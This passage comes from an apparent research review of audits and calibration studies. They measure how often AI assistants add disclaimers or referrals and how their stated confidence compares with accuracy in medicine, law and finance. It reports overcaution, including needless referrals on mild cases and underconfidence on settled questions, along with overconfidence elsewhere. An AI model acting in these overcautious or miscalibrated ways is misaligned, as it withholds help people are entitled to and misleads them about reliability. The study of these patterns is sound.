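Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo also differ greatly between audits. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but Flathers and colleagues, who audited 41 models on mental health in 2026, found them in only 13%. Sharma's team used search queries and counted disclaimers by phrase search with manual review, while Flathers's team used detailed case descriptions and an AI judge. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the model. Changing the questions or the counting method can evidently alter a disclaimer rate as much as several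 years of model development.

Disclaimers also remain common in some models' answers. In the 2026 audit, 21 of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, but Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included one in 47% and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 91%. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern by developer or model generation and compare disclaimers to a house style.

The subject of the question made a difference as well. Sharma and colleagues report these rates:

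| Subject | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | All 17 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7 | 12.6 |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3 | 14.1 |
| Emergencies | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| Test results | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Drug safety and interactions | 0.3 | 2.5 |

Drug questions had the lowest rate of disclaimers. If potential harm determined the rate, drug interactions would be near the top, along with emergencies. A man asking about taking sildenafil with nitroglycerin would have been unlikely to read that the assistant wasn't a doctor. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies' policies may concentrate on emotionally sensitive subjects. Another possible explanation is that the models had better evidence for their answers on drugs, since many drug interactions have documented answers, while questions about moods and symptoms are often open.

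A second part of the audit comes closer to testing the effect of stakes. The researchers showed models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images and asked a standard question about each, such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They classed suspicious mammograms, X-rays showing pneumonia and images of malignant skin conditions as high-risk. Disclaimers were more common for these than for low-risk images, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.023). GPT-4 Turbo, for example, gave a disclaimer for 34% of all mammograms and 52% of those in the most suspicious category.

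The question was the same for every image of a given type, so its wording can't explain the difference, but the difficulty of the images might. A model may recognise a healthy lung more reliably than pneumonia, which would justify less certainty about the high-risk image. Sharma and colleagues did not compare high-risk and low-risk images that the models read equally well.

Models with better diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Disclaimers may therefore partly reflect how good a model is at the task. But newer models could be more accurate and also give fewer disclaimers for unrelated reasons, such as developers wanting shorter answers.

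The paper reports that disclaimers on images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit its own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging the four models equally would give about 10%, so disclaimers on images still became rarer, but by much less than reported.

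### Referrals

Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, seem to have found the opposite. In July 2025 they gave 227 messages that patients had written to doctors on online consultation sites to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised the person to consult a medical professional.

The two audits clash mainly because they counted different things. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements about the assistant's standing and deliberately left out advice to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues put both on one five-point scale:

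1. no disclaimer or referral
2. a general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor"
3. a conditional referral, such as advice to see a doctor if the pain gets worse
4. an explicit referral
5. an urgent referral

Each answer was scored by the highest category it reached. An answer such as "No, don't combine them. Talk to your pharmacist" would count as having no disclaimer in the first audit and as an explicit referral in the second.

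Both audits tested Grok 3, and its results show how much the findings depend on whether an audit counts disclaimers or referrals. Its answers to the 500 health questions contained no disclaimers, but 89% of its answers to the patients' messages contained an explicit or urgent referral.

Flathers and colleagues provide better evidence, because they counted disclaimers and referrals in the same answers. Overall, 85% of the answers advised consulting a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer. GPT-5.6 Sol made a referral in 91% of its answers and never gave a disclaimer. A fall in disclaimers is therefore poor evidence that assistants have become less cautious, since they may still be advising nearly everyone to consult a professional.

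The choice of messages also helps explain the 97% rate. Reis and colleagues started with 1,000 messages and kept only those from people who described undiagnosed symptoms, wanted advice and mentioned no earlier consultation or treatment. A doctor answering such a message by email would often suggest an appointment too. The rate would probably be lower for questions such as how a vaccine works.

### Urgent and mild cases

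A doctor and a psychologist sorted the 227 messages by urgency. They rated 77 as low (self-care or waiting was reasonable), 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. All four models gave stronger referrals as urgency rose. Reis and colleagues' counts imply that 156 of the 160 answers to high-urgency messages contained an explicit or urgent referral. Only 15 of the 308 answers to low-urgency messages told the person to seek help urgently.

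An assistant should be more inclined to refer users to a doctor as the penalty ratio rises, even if its belief in its answer stays the same, because checking becomes more worthwhile. Checking also becomes more worthwhile as that belief falls, so a referral is weak evidence that the assistant is responding to the stakes alone. If the benefit of a right answer is 1 and the penalty ratio is 1, seeing a doctor first is worth up to 0.1 when the belief is 0.95 and up to 0.4 when it is 0.80.

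A reader of the answer alone can't tell whether the assistant made the referral because it was unsure or because a mistake would be serious. Urgent problems may also be harder to diagnose from a short description, in which case both reasons apply. Reis and colleagues did not assess whether the medical advice was right or how sure the models were, but they suggest studying how urgency relates to both.

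Caution is harder to defend in the mild cases. The raters had judged that online advice would be enough at first for the low-urgency messages, but most of the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 gave to them contained an explicit referral. The published counts imply that at least 68% of these answers contained an explicit or urgent referral. A conditional referral, such as "see a doctor if it hasn't cleared up in two weeks", would often have suited the people asking better. DeepSeek V3 gave conditional referrals in 19% of its answers, nearly twice the share of any other model.

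The scoring may exaggerate the problem because GPT-4o, which rated most of the answers, including its own, used the conditional category less often than the doctors who checked a sample. Some of the referrals it rated as explicit may have been conditional. Agreement between GPT-4o and the doctors ranged from moderate for Grok 3's answers (0.42, where 1 is perfect) to substantial for DeepSeek V3's (0.71).

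An assistant can refer someone needlessly without expressing doubt. "This is a common cold and will clear up by itself. See your GP" would score the same as "I can't tell what this is. See your GP". The first answer wastes an appointment, but it states the diagnosis with full confidence. Reis and colleagues therefore have evidence that assistants refer people too often, but not that they hedge too much.

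Two of the 19 case descriptions that Flathers and colleagues used were controls in which treatment was probably unnecessary. One described everyday stress and the other uncomplicated grief three weeks after the death of a spouse. Models advised consulting a professional in 64.3% of answers about stress and 79.2% about grief, compared with 85.4% across all cases.

The models treated the stress case as mild in a separate task, where 29 of them rated lists of possible treatments. In 93% of the ratings for stress, they placed "no treatment" first or joint first. Yet when asked simply what they would recommend, the models still advised consulting a professional in 53% of their answers about stress. Some of that advice may have been sensible, because the researchers counted "see a therapist if this goes on" the same way as "see a therapist".

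Disclaimers followed a different pattern, which looks more like the common complaint. Only 2.2% of answers to the open question about stress contained one. The rate rose to about 21% when the question was whether the model would recommend any medication, almost exactly the average for medication questions across all 19 cases. Asking about medication seems to have mattered much more than the severity of the problem.

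This is compatible with the earlier finding that drug questions attracted the fewest disclaimers, because Sharma and colleagues asked about the safety of medicines and how they interact, while Flathers and colleagues asked the model to recommend one. Choosing a drug for somebody is much closer to a doctor's job, and to the regulated advice that some developers' rules restrict. An assistant that responds to such a request by saying it isn't a doctor is reacting to the kind of help requested, and may still be entirely sure that everyday stress doesn't call for medication.

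### When the facts stay the same and the asker changes

Flathers and colleagues wrote each case in three ways: as a clinician describing a patient, as a caregiver describing a loved one, and as the person with the problem. They kept the symptoms, duration and severity as similar as possible. All 41 models made fewer referrals when a clinician seemed to be asking.

| Answers | With a referral (%) | With a disclaimer (%) |
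|---|---|---|
| To patients | 95.1 | 13.8 |
| To caregivers | 95.3 | 14.3 |
| To clinicians | 65.9 | 5.5 |

Some models advised consulting a professional far more often when answering patients than when answering clinicians. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 86% of its answers to patients and 18% of its answers to clinicians. Bad treatment would harm the same patient in either case, so severity can't explain the difference. But a clinician is already a professional and can catch a mistake that a patient might act on.

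Patients also gave the models less information than clinicians did. In the 17 cases that described a disorder, the clinician always named the diagnosis, while the patient named it in seven and the caregiver in six. A referral can supply a missing diagnosis, so part of the gap may reflect the models being less sure what was wrong. A fairer comparison would have every asker name the same diagnosis.

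The referral rates are probably somewhat overestimated. Human checkers found advice to consult a professional in 74% of the answers they checked, against 85% for the AI judge. Two people checking the same answer agreed on whether it gave such advice only 77% of the time, which is modest given that most answers do, so two people would often agree by chance. Errors in this labeling are unlikely to explain a 29-point gap that appears in the same direction in every model.

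Patients also got less specific information. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, models sometimes mentioned adding one of two antipsychotic drugs if the first treatment worked only partly. They gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians and 4 of 82 mentions to patients and caregivers. A typical answer to a layperson said that doctors "sometimes" add such a drug. This is true, though less specific than a dose, and patients can't prescribe the drug themselves.

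In one case, the researchers could compare how often models recommended a drug with how they rated it. The drug was lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant and the only medicine that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. On the open question, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. Twenty of the models that rated the drug never recommended it to patients on that question, yet their ratings, on a scale from −3 to +3, averaged +2.0 for the clinician's version of the case and +2.2 for the patient's.

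These models left out an option that they had rated highly. This is the closest these audits come to comparing a model's private assessment with its answer, although a rating of a drug's suitability isn't a probability that the answer is right. The omission may also have been justified, because the drug carries significant risks for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder, and a patient's own account may not distinguish these from binge eating. The models were not refusing to discuss medication, since 79% of the answers recommended it when patients asked about it specifically.

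In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of 60 general health questions that they considered low-risk, such as one about the age limits for a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). They wrote each question in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial language, and with and without medical terms. One prompt might use "9-valent HPV vaccine" and another "9-type HPV shot". Three ways of opening the message and three framings brought the total to 4,320 prompts, which they gave to five models.

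The models' answers to medical questions contained almost no disclaimers or deflection (avoiding the question or sending the user elsewhere). On scales from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), every model averaged between 1.000 and 1.002 on both. This is good evidence against the broadest version of the complaint, that assistants attach warnings to anything medical.

Xu and colleagues did not penalise advice to seek urgent care for specific warning signs, which they treated as useful guidance. Their "low-risk" label describes the request for information more than the harm a wrong answer could do. One question was about when doctors can rely on ten days of observation after possible rabies exposure, and a wrong answer could be fatal. *MIRA* therefore doesn't provide a purely low-stakes set of answers to compare with those given to patients' messages in the other audits.

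In the audits, people who described their own symptoms nearly always got a referral, while people who asked general questions almost never got a disclaimer or a deflection. Whether the request is personal may explain this difference better than its medical subject, because answers to general questions don't depend on facts about the user. The audits used different models and scales, so testing this would require giving the same models a general and a personal version of each question.

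Prompts with less knowledgeable phrasing got answers that left out more important information, scoring 0.117 points worse on average on a 1-to-5 scale for omissions. The effect was small but went in the same direction in all five models. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so the models had omitted information, such as time limits or next steps, rather than stated it wrongly. Counting only disclaimers and refusals would have missed this difference.

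Xu and colleagues also opened some prompts with a statement that the user knew the model wasn't a doctor and wouldn't treat the answer as medical advice. If models held back information mainly to avoid responsibility, the statement should have produced fuller answers. In English the answers became slightly less full, by 0.056 points, and in Chinese there was no reliable change. But the models were already giving almost no disclaimers, so the statement had little defensive caution to remove.

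### Legal and financial answers

Comparable audits outside medicine are scarce. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) is the main one for law. It adapts 65 US court cases about people accused of practising law without a licence into conversations in which someone explains their problem and makes three requests. The cases cover immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, home repossession and family law. In one conversation, a couple behind on their mortgage ask which documents to file in court, then ask for help writing them, and finally ask which legal authorities to cite.

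The researchers tested 23 models and collected 26,910 answers, of which 81.0% suggested consulting a lawyer or a legal aid organisation. Strong suggestions, such as "you should contact an attorney", appeared in 61.5% of answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 38.8% for OpenAI's chat-latest to 96.0% for Google's small Gemma 2 2B.

These referrals often came with advice rather than replacing it. By the standards in the court cases, 58.4% of the answers gave legal advice, meaning they applied the law to the user's own situation. Since 81.0% also contained a referral, at least 39% of all answers must have contained both. Such an answer gives the user a draft or a recommended strategy as well as a suggestion to see a lawyer.

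Escher and colleagues conclude that newer models give more legal advice and make fewer referrals. The evidence for the first claim is strong (p = 0.0038). The evidence for the second is weaker, because if there were no trend, a decline of that size would appear about 8% of the time. Legal advice became more common after Anthropic dropped a rule against it, with Claude Fable 5 giving it 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so the rule change may not be the only cause.

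An example from the paper shows that an answer can omit a disclaimer and still hedge. An employee shouts "I resign" during an argument and asks whether it counts. GPT-3.5 Turbo began its answer with a disclaimer that it was not a lawyer. The quoted part of GPT-5.5's answer had no such disclaimer and went straight to the employee's position, assuming that they lived in California, but it said that the employer "may very likely" treat the outburst as a resignation.

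Referrals also became less frequent as conversations went on. In 22 of the 23 models, the rate fell between the first answer and the second, typically by 12.6 percentage points. Escher and colleagues take this as a reason to test whole conversations instead of single answers. An assistant that has just told someone to call a lawyer has less reason to repeat it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models became less careful. The medical audits used only single messages, so they may overstate how often people see a referral in a longer conversation.

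Lawyers who read some of the transcripts complained that the models weren't cautious enough. They found that the models often failed to ask for facts a competent lawyer would need, such as whether a homeowner could afford to keep the house. One described a set of detailed instructions from Claude Fable 5 as worrying "in its certainty". The four lawyers read only ten conversations each, so their comments can't establish how common the problem is, but they do show that an answer can contain overconfident advice and still end with a referral.

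Escher and colleagues wanted to study dangerous advice, so all 65 cases involved serious consequences, such as deportation or the loss of a home, with no low-stakes legal questions for comparison. The 81% could therefore reflect the danger, legal subjects in general or requests that depend on personal details. In a smaller comparison within the audit, 21 of the 23 models gave legal advice more often when the prompt included where the user lived, by a median of 4.4 points. This is consistent with models holding back partly because they lacked facts.

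No audit seems to have counted disclaimers and referrals across a large set of answers about finance. The closest evidence is a single observation in the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*. Gemini responded to an investment scenario by recommending a financial professional instead of naming an amount, which combines a referral with abstention. The study covered seven chatbots, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Inconsistent and Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* (2026), and mainly tested whether recommendations changed with the user's race or gender.

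Other researchers have measured the financial advice itself. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 US adults write requests for help with saving and investing, then analysed GPT-5.2's advice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) describes an audit in which seven models had to state what percentage of a client's financial assets should be in stocks. Asking for a percentage is a good way to compare recommendations, but it discourages the disclaimers and referrals that an ordinary conversation might contain.

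Financial advice can also be cautious without sounding uncertain. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended more saving and fewer stocks when people mentioned uncertainty about the economy. It also recommended a smaller share in stock funds when an otherwise identical request came from a woman instead of a man. "Put 40% in stocks" is more cautious than "put 70% in stocks", but an assistant can say either with complete confidence. Researchers studying how stakes affect expressed certainty would therefore have to separate how risky the advice is from how sure the assistant sounds.

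A better financial audit could use questions with settled answers. Researchers might ask a model whether a particular tax deadline applies to two people who differ only in owing $50 or $50,000. They could use repeated answers to check that the model is equally reliable in both cases, then count hedges, disclaimers and referrals separately. More referrals for the larger debt would be sensible, because a mistake would cost more while checking would cost the same. If the model also changed "the deadline applies to you" to "the deadline may apply to you", it would be expressing less certainty about the same rule.

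## Stated confidence compared with accuracy in medicine, law and finance

Calibration studies compare the confidence a model states with how often it is right, while audits count the cautions in its answers without measuring how reliable the answers are. If high stakes made models sound less sure than they should, their stated confidence would fall below their accuracy in medicine, law and finance. On medical exam questions, most models state more confidence than their accuracy supports. A few of the more accurate models state too little, but models also do this on easy science and reading questions, where a wrong answer would harm nobody.

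### Medical exam questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from licensing exams in five medical specialties. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, bringing the total to 1,965. The models had to choose one of four answers and divide 100% among the four. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results come from an older generation of assistants.

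| Model | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 69.7 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 63.0 | −10.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7 | 68.5 | −3.2 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0 | 84.1 | +18.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4 | 57.3 | −6.1 |
| Llama OpenBio | 59.2 | 77.9 | +18.7 |
| Gemini | 59.1 | 86.5 | +27.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8 | 57.7 | −0.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 50.6 | 84.3 | +33.7 |
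| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 82.3 | +33.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4 | 80.0 | +31.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0 | 75.5 | +29.5 |

Seven models were overconfident, by 18 to 34 points. Qwen2-72B's confidence matched its accuracy, and the other four were underconfident by 3 to 11 points. Those four include the three most accurate models, so someone who tested only the best assistants of the time would have found some support for the common complaint.

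That support is weak, because every model answered the same questions at the same stakes. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same company, yet GPT-4's stated confidence was 21 points higher and its accuracy was lower. The study also asked only medical questions, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would have stated equally low confidence on a subject like geography. GPT-4o's confidence was also little help in judging a particular answer, since it averaged 64% when the answer was right and 59% when it was wrong. No model had a gap larger than 6 points.

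In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and four older models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. They asked for a single confidence figure with each answer. They then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and counted a model as abstaining if it chose this option.

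| Model | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Abstained after removal (%) | Stated confidence after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 19.2 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 90.9 | 38.2 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6 | 90.1 | 36.8 | 87.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0 | 90.8 | 15.6 | 97.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 98.7 | 23.8 | 99.8 |

On the intact questions, only GPT-5 stated less confidence than its accuracy justified, and only by 2 points. That gap may be due to chance, which could move the measured accuracy on 500 questions by about 3 points either way.

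GPT-4o was 11 points underconfident in Omar's study and 12 points overconfident in this one, although both used medical exam questions and its accuracy was similar. The most likely reason is that the researchers asked for its confidence in different ways. A model that has to divide 100% among four options may give each wrong option 5%, leaving at most 85% for its own answer, a limit that doesn't apply when it gives a single confidence figure. The questions also differed, but the reversal shows that one figure for "confidence in medicine" establishes little.

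Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried to make the models more cautious by adding warnings to the intact questions. In the strongest warning, they told the model that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if uncertain. Stated confidence fell by only 1 to 4 points. The clinical details hadn't changed and the models were about as accurate as before, so a well-calibrated model should hardly have changed its confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues instead treat the small drop as a failure to recognise uncertainty. The result is some evidence against a stakes effect on stated percentages, since even an explicit request for caution barely lowered them.

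After the researchers removed the right answer, every model was badly overconfident. GPT-5 lowered its confidence by 12 points, more than any other model, but it still abstained on fewer than one question in five. The replacement option, "insufficient information", may partly explain these results. The questions still contained all their clinical details, so a model that detected that the right answer was missing could reasonably have rejected this option as false too.

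*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) avoids this problem by using different wording for a missing answer and for missing context. It also told the model in the prompt that one option covered such cases. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 92 of 100 intact questions correctly and abstained on 82 and 80 of 100 in the two missing-information conditions. Newer models may be better at abstaining, or the clearer prompt may have helped. These figures measure abstention, not stated confidence.

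### Underconfidence on easy questions

A model can be overconfident on average across medical questions and still express too little confidence in well-established answers, such as that sildenafil and nitrates should not be taken together. This happens when its overconfidence on contested questions outweighs its underconfidence on settled ones.

| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Difference (points) |
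|---|---|---|---|
| 100 settled | 99 | 90 | −9 |
| 100 contested | 60 | 85 | +25 |
| All 200 | 79.5 | 87.5 | +8 |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the model was overconfident in medicine, even though a user who asked only settled questions would find it too cautious. The common complaint is about settled questions, so averages like those in the medical studies can't refute it.

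Real models show this pattern outside medicine. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. But all except the smallest model were consistently underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

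Different tests vary in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test in which only the difficulty varied. Models had to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current age, and then state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities came from US life tables. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year range, when the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, when it was 92.0%.

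Michael and colleagues explain this as a "hard-easy effect", which psychologists have long observed in people. As questions get harder, stated confidence falls less than accuracy does. A model that always states a confidence between 80% and 90% will overstate its confidence on hard questions and understate it on easy ones.

We would therefore expect underconfidence about a settled medical fact even if stakes had no effect. In the example above, the model states 90% confidence in medical answers that are right 99% of the time. If it also states 90% on equally settled trivia, the stakes effect is zero and the model is underconfident about easy questions in general. If it states 98% on the trivia, the stakes effect is minus 8 points, even though the medical figures are the same.

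The problem persists in newer models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a random guesser that correctly reported its chance of being right.

### Hedging words in medicine and law

Percentages are rare in ordinary conversation, so hedging words may better reflect what users see. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, prompted seven models to include one phrase such as "fairly certain" with each answer. The seven question sets included MedMCQA (medical) and CaseHOLD (legal). For each phrase, the researchers calculated how often the answers containing it were right. If 150 of a model's 200 "fairly certain" answers are right, the phrase has an accuracy of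 75%.

If high stakes make a model hedge more than it should in medicine, its hedged medical answers should be right more often than answers with the same hedge in other fields. For example, answers containing "probably" might be right 80% of the time on trivia and 95% of the time on medicine.

Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of answers given with the same phrase varied greatly between question sets. It tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on each set, with an average correlation of 0.76, so the difficulty of the questions seems to account for much of the variation. Liu and colleagues did not test whether medicine and law departed from this pattern.

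The researchers checked how well a phrase's accuracy on one part of a question set predicted its accuracy on the rest. The average error was 6.3 points for medicine, 6.7 for school mathematics and 9.5 for law, compared with 16.0 for a broad mix of subjects. Models therefore use these phrases about as consistently in medicine as in mathematics. They could still be consistently too cautious, for example by saying "possibly" about every settled drug interaction. The researchers also collected confidence as percentages, but they averaged the calibration error over all seven sets, so there is no separate figure for medicine or law.

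The study's small comparison of base and instruction-tuned models can't show whether training adds caution in medicine or law, because it covers only yes-or-no trivia and common-sense questions. The base models produced significantly fewer of these phrases, which might suggest that training teaches models to hedge, but the count includes confident phrases as well as hedges. The prompt also instructed the models to use a phrase, and base models are worse at following instructions. The result is therefore compatible with reward models' general tendency to score hedges lower.

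Ulmer and colleagues compared subjects more directly by asking six commercial models 100 questions from each of several areas of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The models could express confidence as a percentage, with a hedging or emphatic phrase, or not at all. Their choices and their calibration varied greatly by subject and by model. The models weren't generally more cautious in sensitive subjects, and the calibration error used in the study doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

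Their other results suggest explanations unrelated to stakes. Phrases that are common in news articles, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers also tended to be common in the models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. Social setting mattered too. When the models played a citizen answering a monarch's trivia questions, they almost always commented on their certainty, while in a neutral setting most used only one form of expression or none.

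### Financial questions

No study seems to have compared stated percentages with accuracy on ordinary, answerable questions about finance. Several come close:

- *FinTrust* (2025) records whether models call themselves "certain" or "uncertain", but every question in that part of the test is deliberately unanswerable. A model can only be too sure of such answers, so the test can't detect excessive caution.
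- *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. It measures accuracy and estimates confidence from the consistency of repeated answers, without using a confidence figure that the model states.
- *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) concerns models that read financial charts and documents, which is a different task from answering a saver's question.

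*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes finance, medicine, law and mathematics in one collection. For one small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 92% of its solutions to mathematics problems were correct, against 47% in law, 26% in finance and 23% in medicine. A model with those results should express much less confidence in finance than in mathematics whatever the stakes, so a simple comparison of confidence across subjects would mislead.

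### Estimating belief without asking the model

Accuracy shows how sure a model should be, but not what it believes. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimate belief from repeated answers as follows:

1. The model answers a question, using at most one hedge per sentence, and the researchers split the answer into sentences.
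2. The model answers the same question several more times.
3. Another language model checks each sentence of the original answer against each new answer and looks for contradictions.
4. The model's belief in a sentence is the share of new answers that don't contradict it.
5. The researchers average this belief over all the sentences that contain a given hedge.

In symbols, if $K$ is the number of new answers and $c$ of them contradict the sentence, the belief is

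$$b = 1 - \frac{c}{K}$$

Suppose a model writes "The treaty was probably signed in 1848", and 3 of 20 new answers give another year, so its belief in the sentence is 0.85. If "probably" also appears in two other sentences, with beliefs of 0.65 and 0.90, the average belief for the word is 0.80.

Liu and Cohan applied this to 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated the value each phrase stood for in a model's answers to one set, then measured how far the model's actual belief was from that value in new answers. The average error was 8 to 16 points, depending on the model, on more questions from the same set, and 12 to 29 points on different sets. For GPT-5 it rose from 11 points to 26, so someone who had learned how to interpret GPT-5's hedges on one kind of question could still badly misjudge them on another.

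Models seemed to rank phrases fairly consistently from weak to strong, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation across question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether the hedge is "likely" or "possibly".

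A stakes effect could make the same hedge express different levels of confidence in different subjects. Liu and Cohan found such differences between question sets, but they did not sort the sets by stakes. For most models, the confidence behind a given phrase also rose with accuracy on the set, which again points to difficulty as the cause.

One of their results deserves a closer look in medicine. They compared the model's belief with how decisive people find each phrase, and in the examples they plot, the mismatch was larger for phrases the model used when its belief was high. Such a mismatch can come from saying "probably" when every repeated answer agrees or from stating something flatly when the answers disagree, and the measure doesn't distinguish the two.

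### Internal and stated confidence

Word probabilities are another way to estimate a model's belief. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and word probabilities on individual questions. The correlation rose to 0.48 when they averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt. Subject averages can therefore look orderly even though a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to any one answer.

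A comparison of base and instruction-tuned models found no sign that training made the models more cautious overall. The instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence, and their average calibration error was 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the base models. But most of the tasks concerned language and reasoning, so training could still have lowered confidence on medical questions.

Word probabilities can also make a model seem to understate its belief when it doesn't. Michael and colleagues found that word probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models. But the models had reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", it will give C a probability close to 1 because it is continuing its own text. A probability measured at that point will overstate how sure the model was.

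In Tahermazandarani's test with the right answers removed, stated confidence was slightly below word probability for GPT-4o (86% against 88%) and GPT-4o-mini (87% against 91%), but far above it for Mistral-7B (100% against 66%) and LLaMA-3-8B (97% against 28%). LLaMA's 28% is barely more than the 25% that an even split across four options would give, so its true belief may have been higher than measured. The results for all four models give little support to the idea that medical subjects make models greatly understate their belief.

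Percentages, hedges and abstention may also depend on different processes inside a model. Mazzaccara and colleagues found that one small model was far more overconfident in scores than in words. They also looked for the features behind its hedges, meaning patterns of internal activity that respond to a particular kind of input. They picked the 20 features that did most to produce "might" and "could", then strengthened them in cases where the model had wrongly expressed certainty.

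| How the model expressed certainty | Errors before | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "is" or "might" | 34 | 32 |
| An answer or "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Weakening the same features when the model had hedged correctly removed the hedging entirely. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that this model is certain by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default. The features also contribute to abstention, but they hardly affect the scores, because the model already gave the top score a probability of about 95%.

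If larger models work similarly, training could teach an assistant to say "might" about medicines without changing the percentages it states. The flat stated confidence in RiskEval would then be weak evidence about hedging. This is only a possibility, because the evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter model answering logic puzzles. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a related finding by Miao and Ungar, that models represent the confidence they state and the likelihood that they are right in unrelated directions of their internal activity.

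### Comparing subjects at equal belief

To find out whether high stakes make a model express less certainty, researchers would have to keep constant how strongly the model believes its answers, and separate the effect of the stakes from that of the subject. Medical exams contain many low-stakes questions, such as how many bones are in the hand, and a model might be cautious about these as well as about drug interactions.

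A study could start with high-stakes and low-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance, plus some trivia, all with settled answers. The researchers would ask a model each question many times without mentioning confidence and keep the questions it nearly always gets right. In some fresh conversations, they would then ask these questions again and have the model give its confidence as a percentage. In others, they would ask the questions normally and count hedges, disclaimers, referrals and abstentions separately. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, defines calibration in a similar way, by comparing a model's stated confidence on a question with its accuracy over repeated answers.

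For the percentages, the analysis could use the model

$$s_i = f(b_i) + \beta H_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $s_i$ is the stated confidence on question $i$, $b_i$ is the belief, $H_i$ is 1 for a high-stakes question and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains unexplained. The function $f$ allows for a model that is too modest or too sure at a given level of belief, including the hard-easy effect. The stakes effect is $\beta$. Within medicine, $\beta$ compares dangerous questions with harmless ones, so a general caution about medical subjects can't produce it.

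Suppose the model's belief is 0.99 on every question. Several results are possible:

| Trivia (%) | Low-stakes medicine (%) | High-stakes medicine (%) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 89 | Stakes lower stated confidence |
| 97 | 89 | 89 | Medical subjects lower it, whatever the stakes |
| 89 | 89 | 89 | The model is too modest about easy questions |

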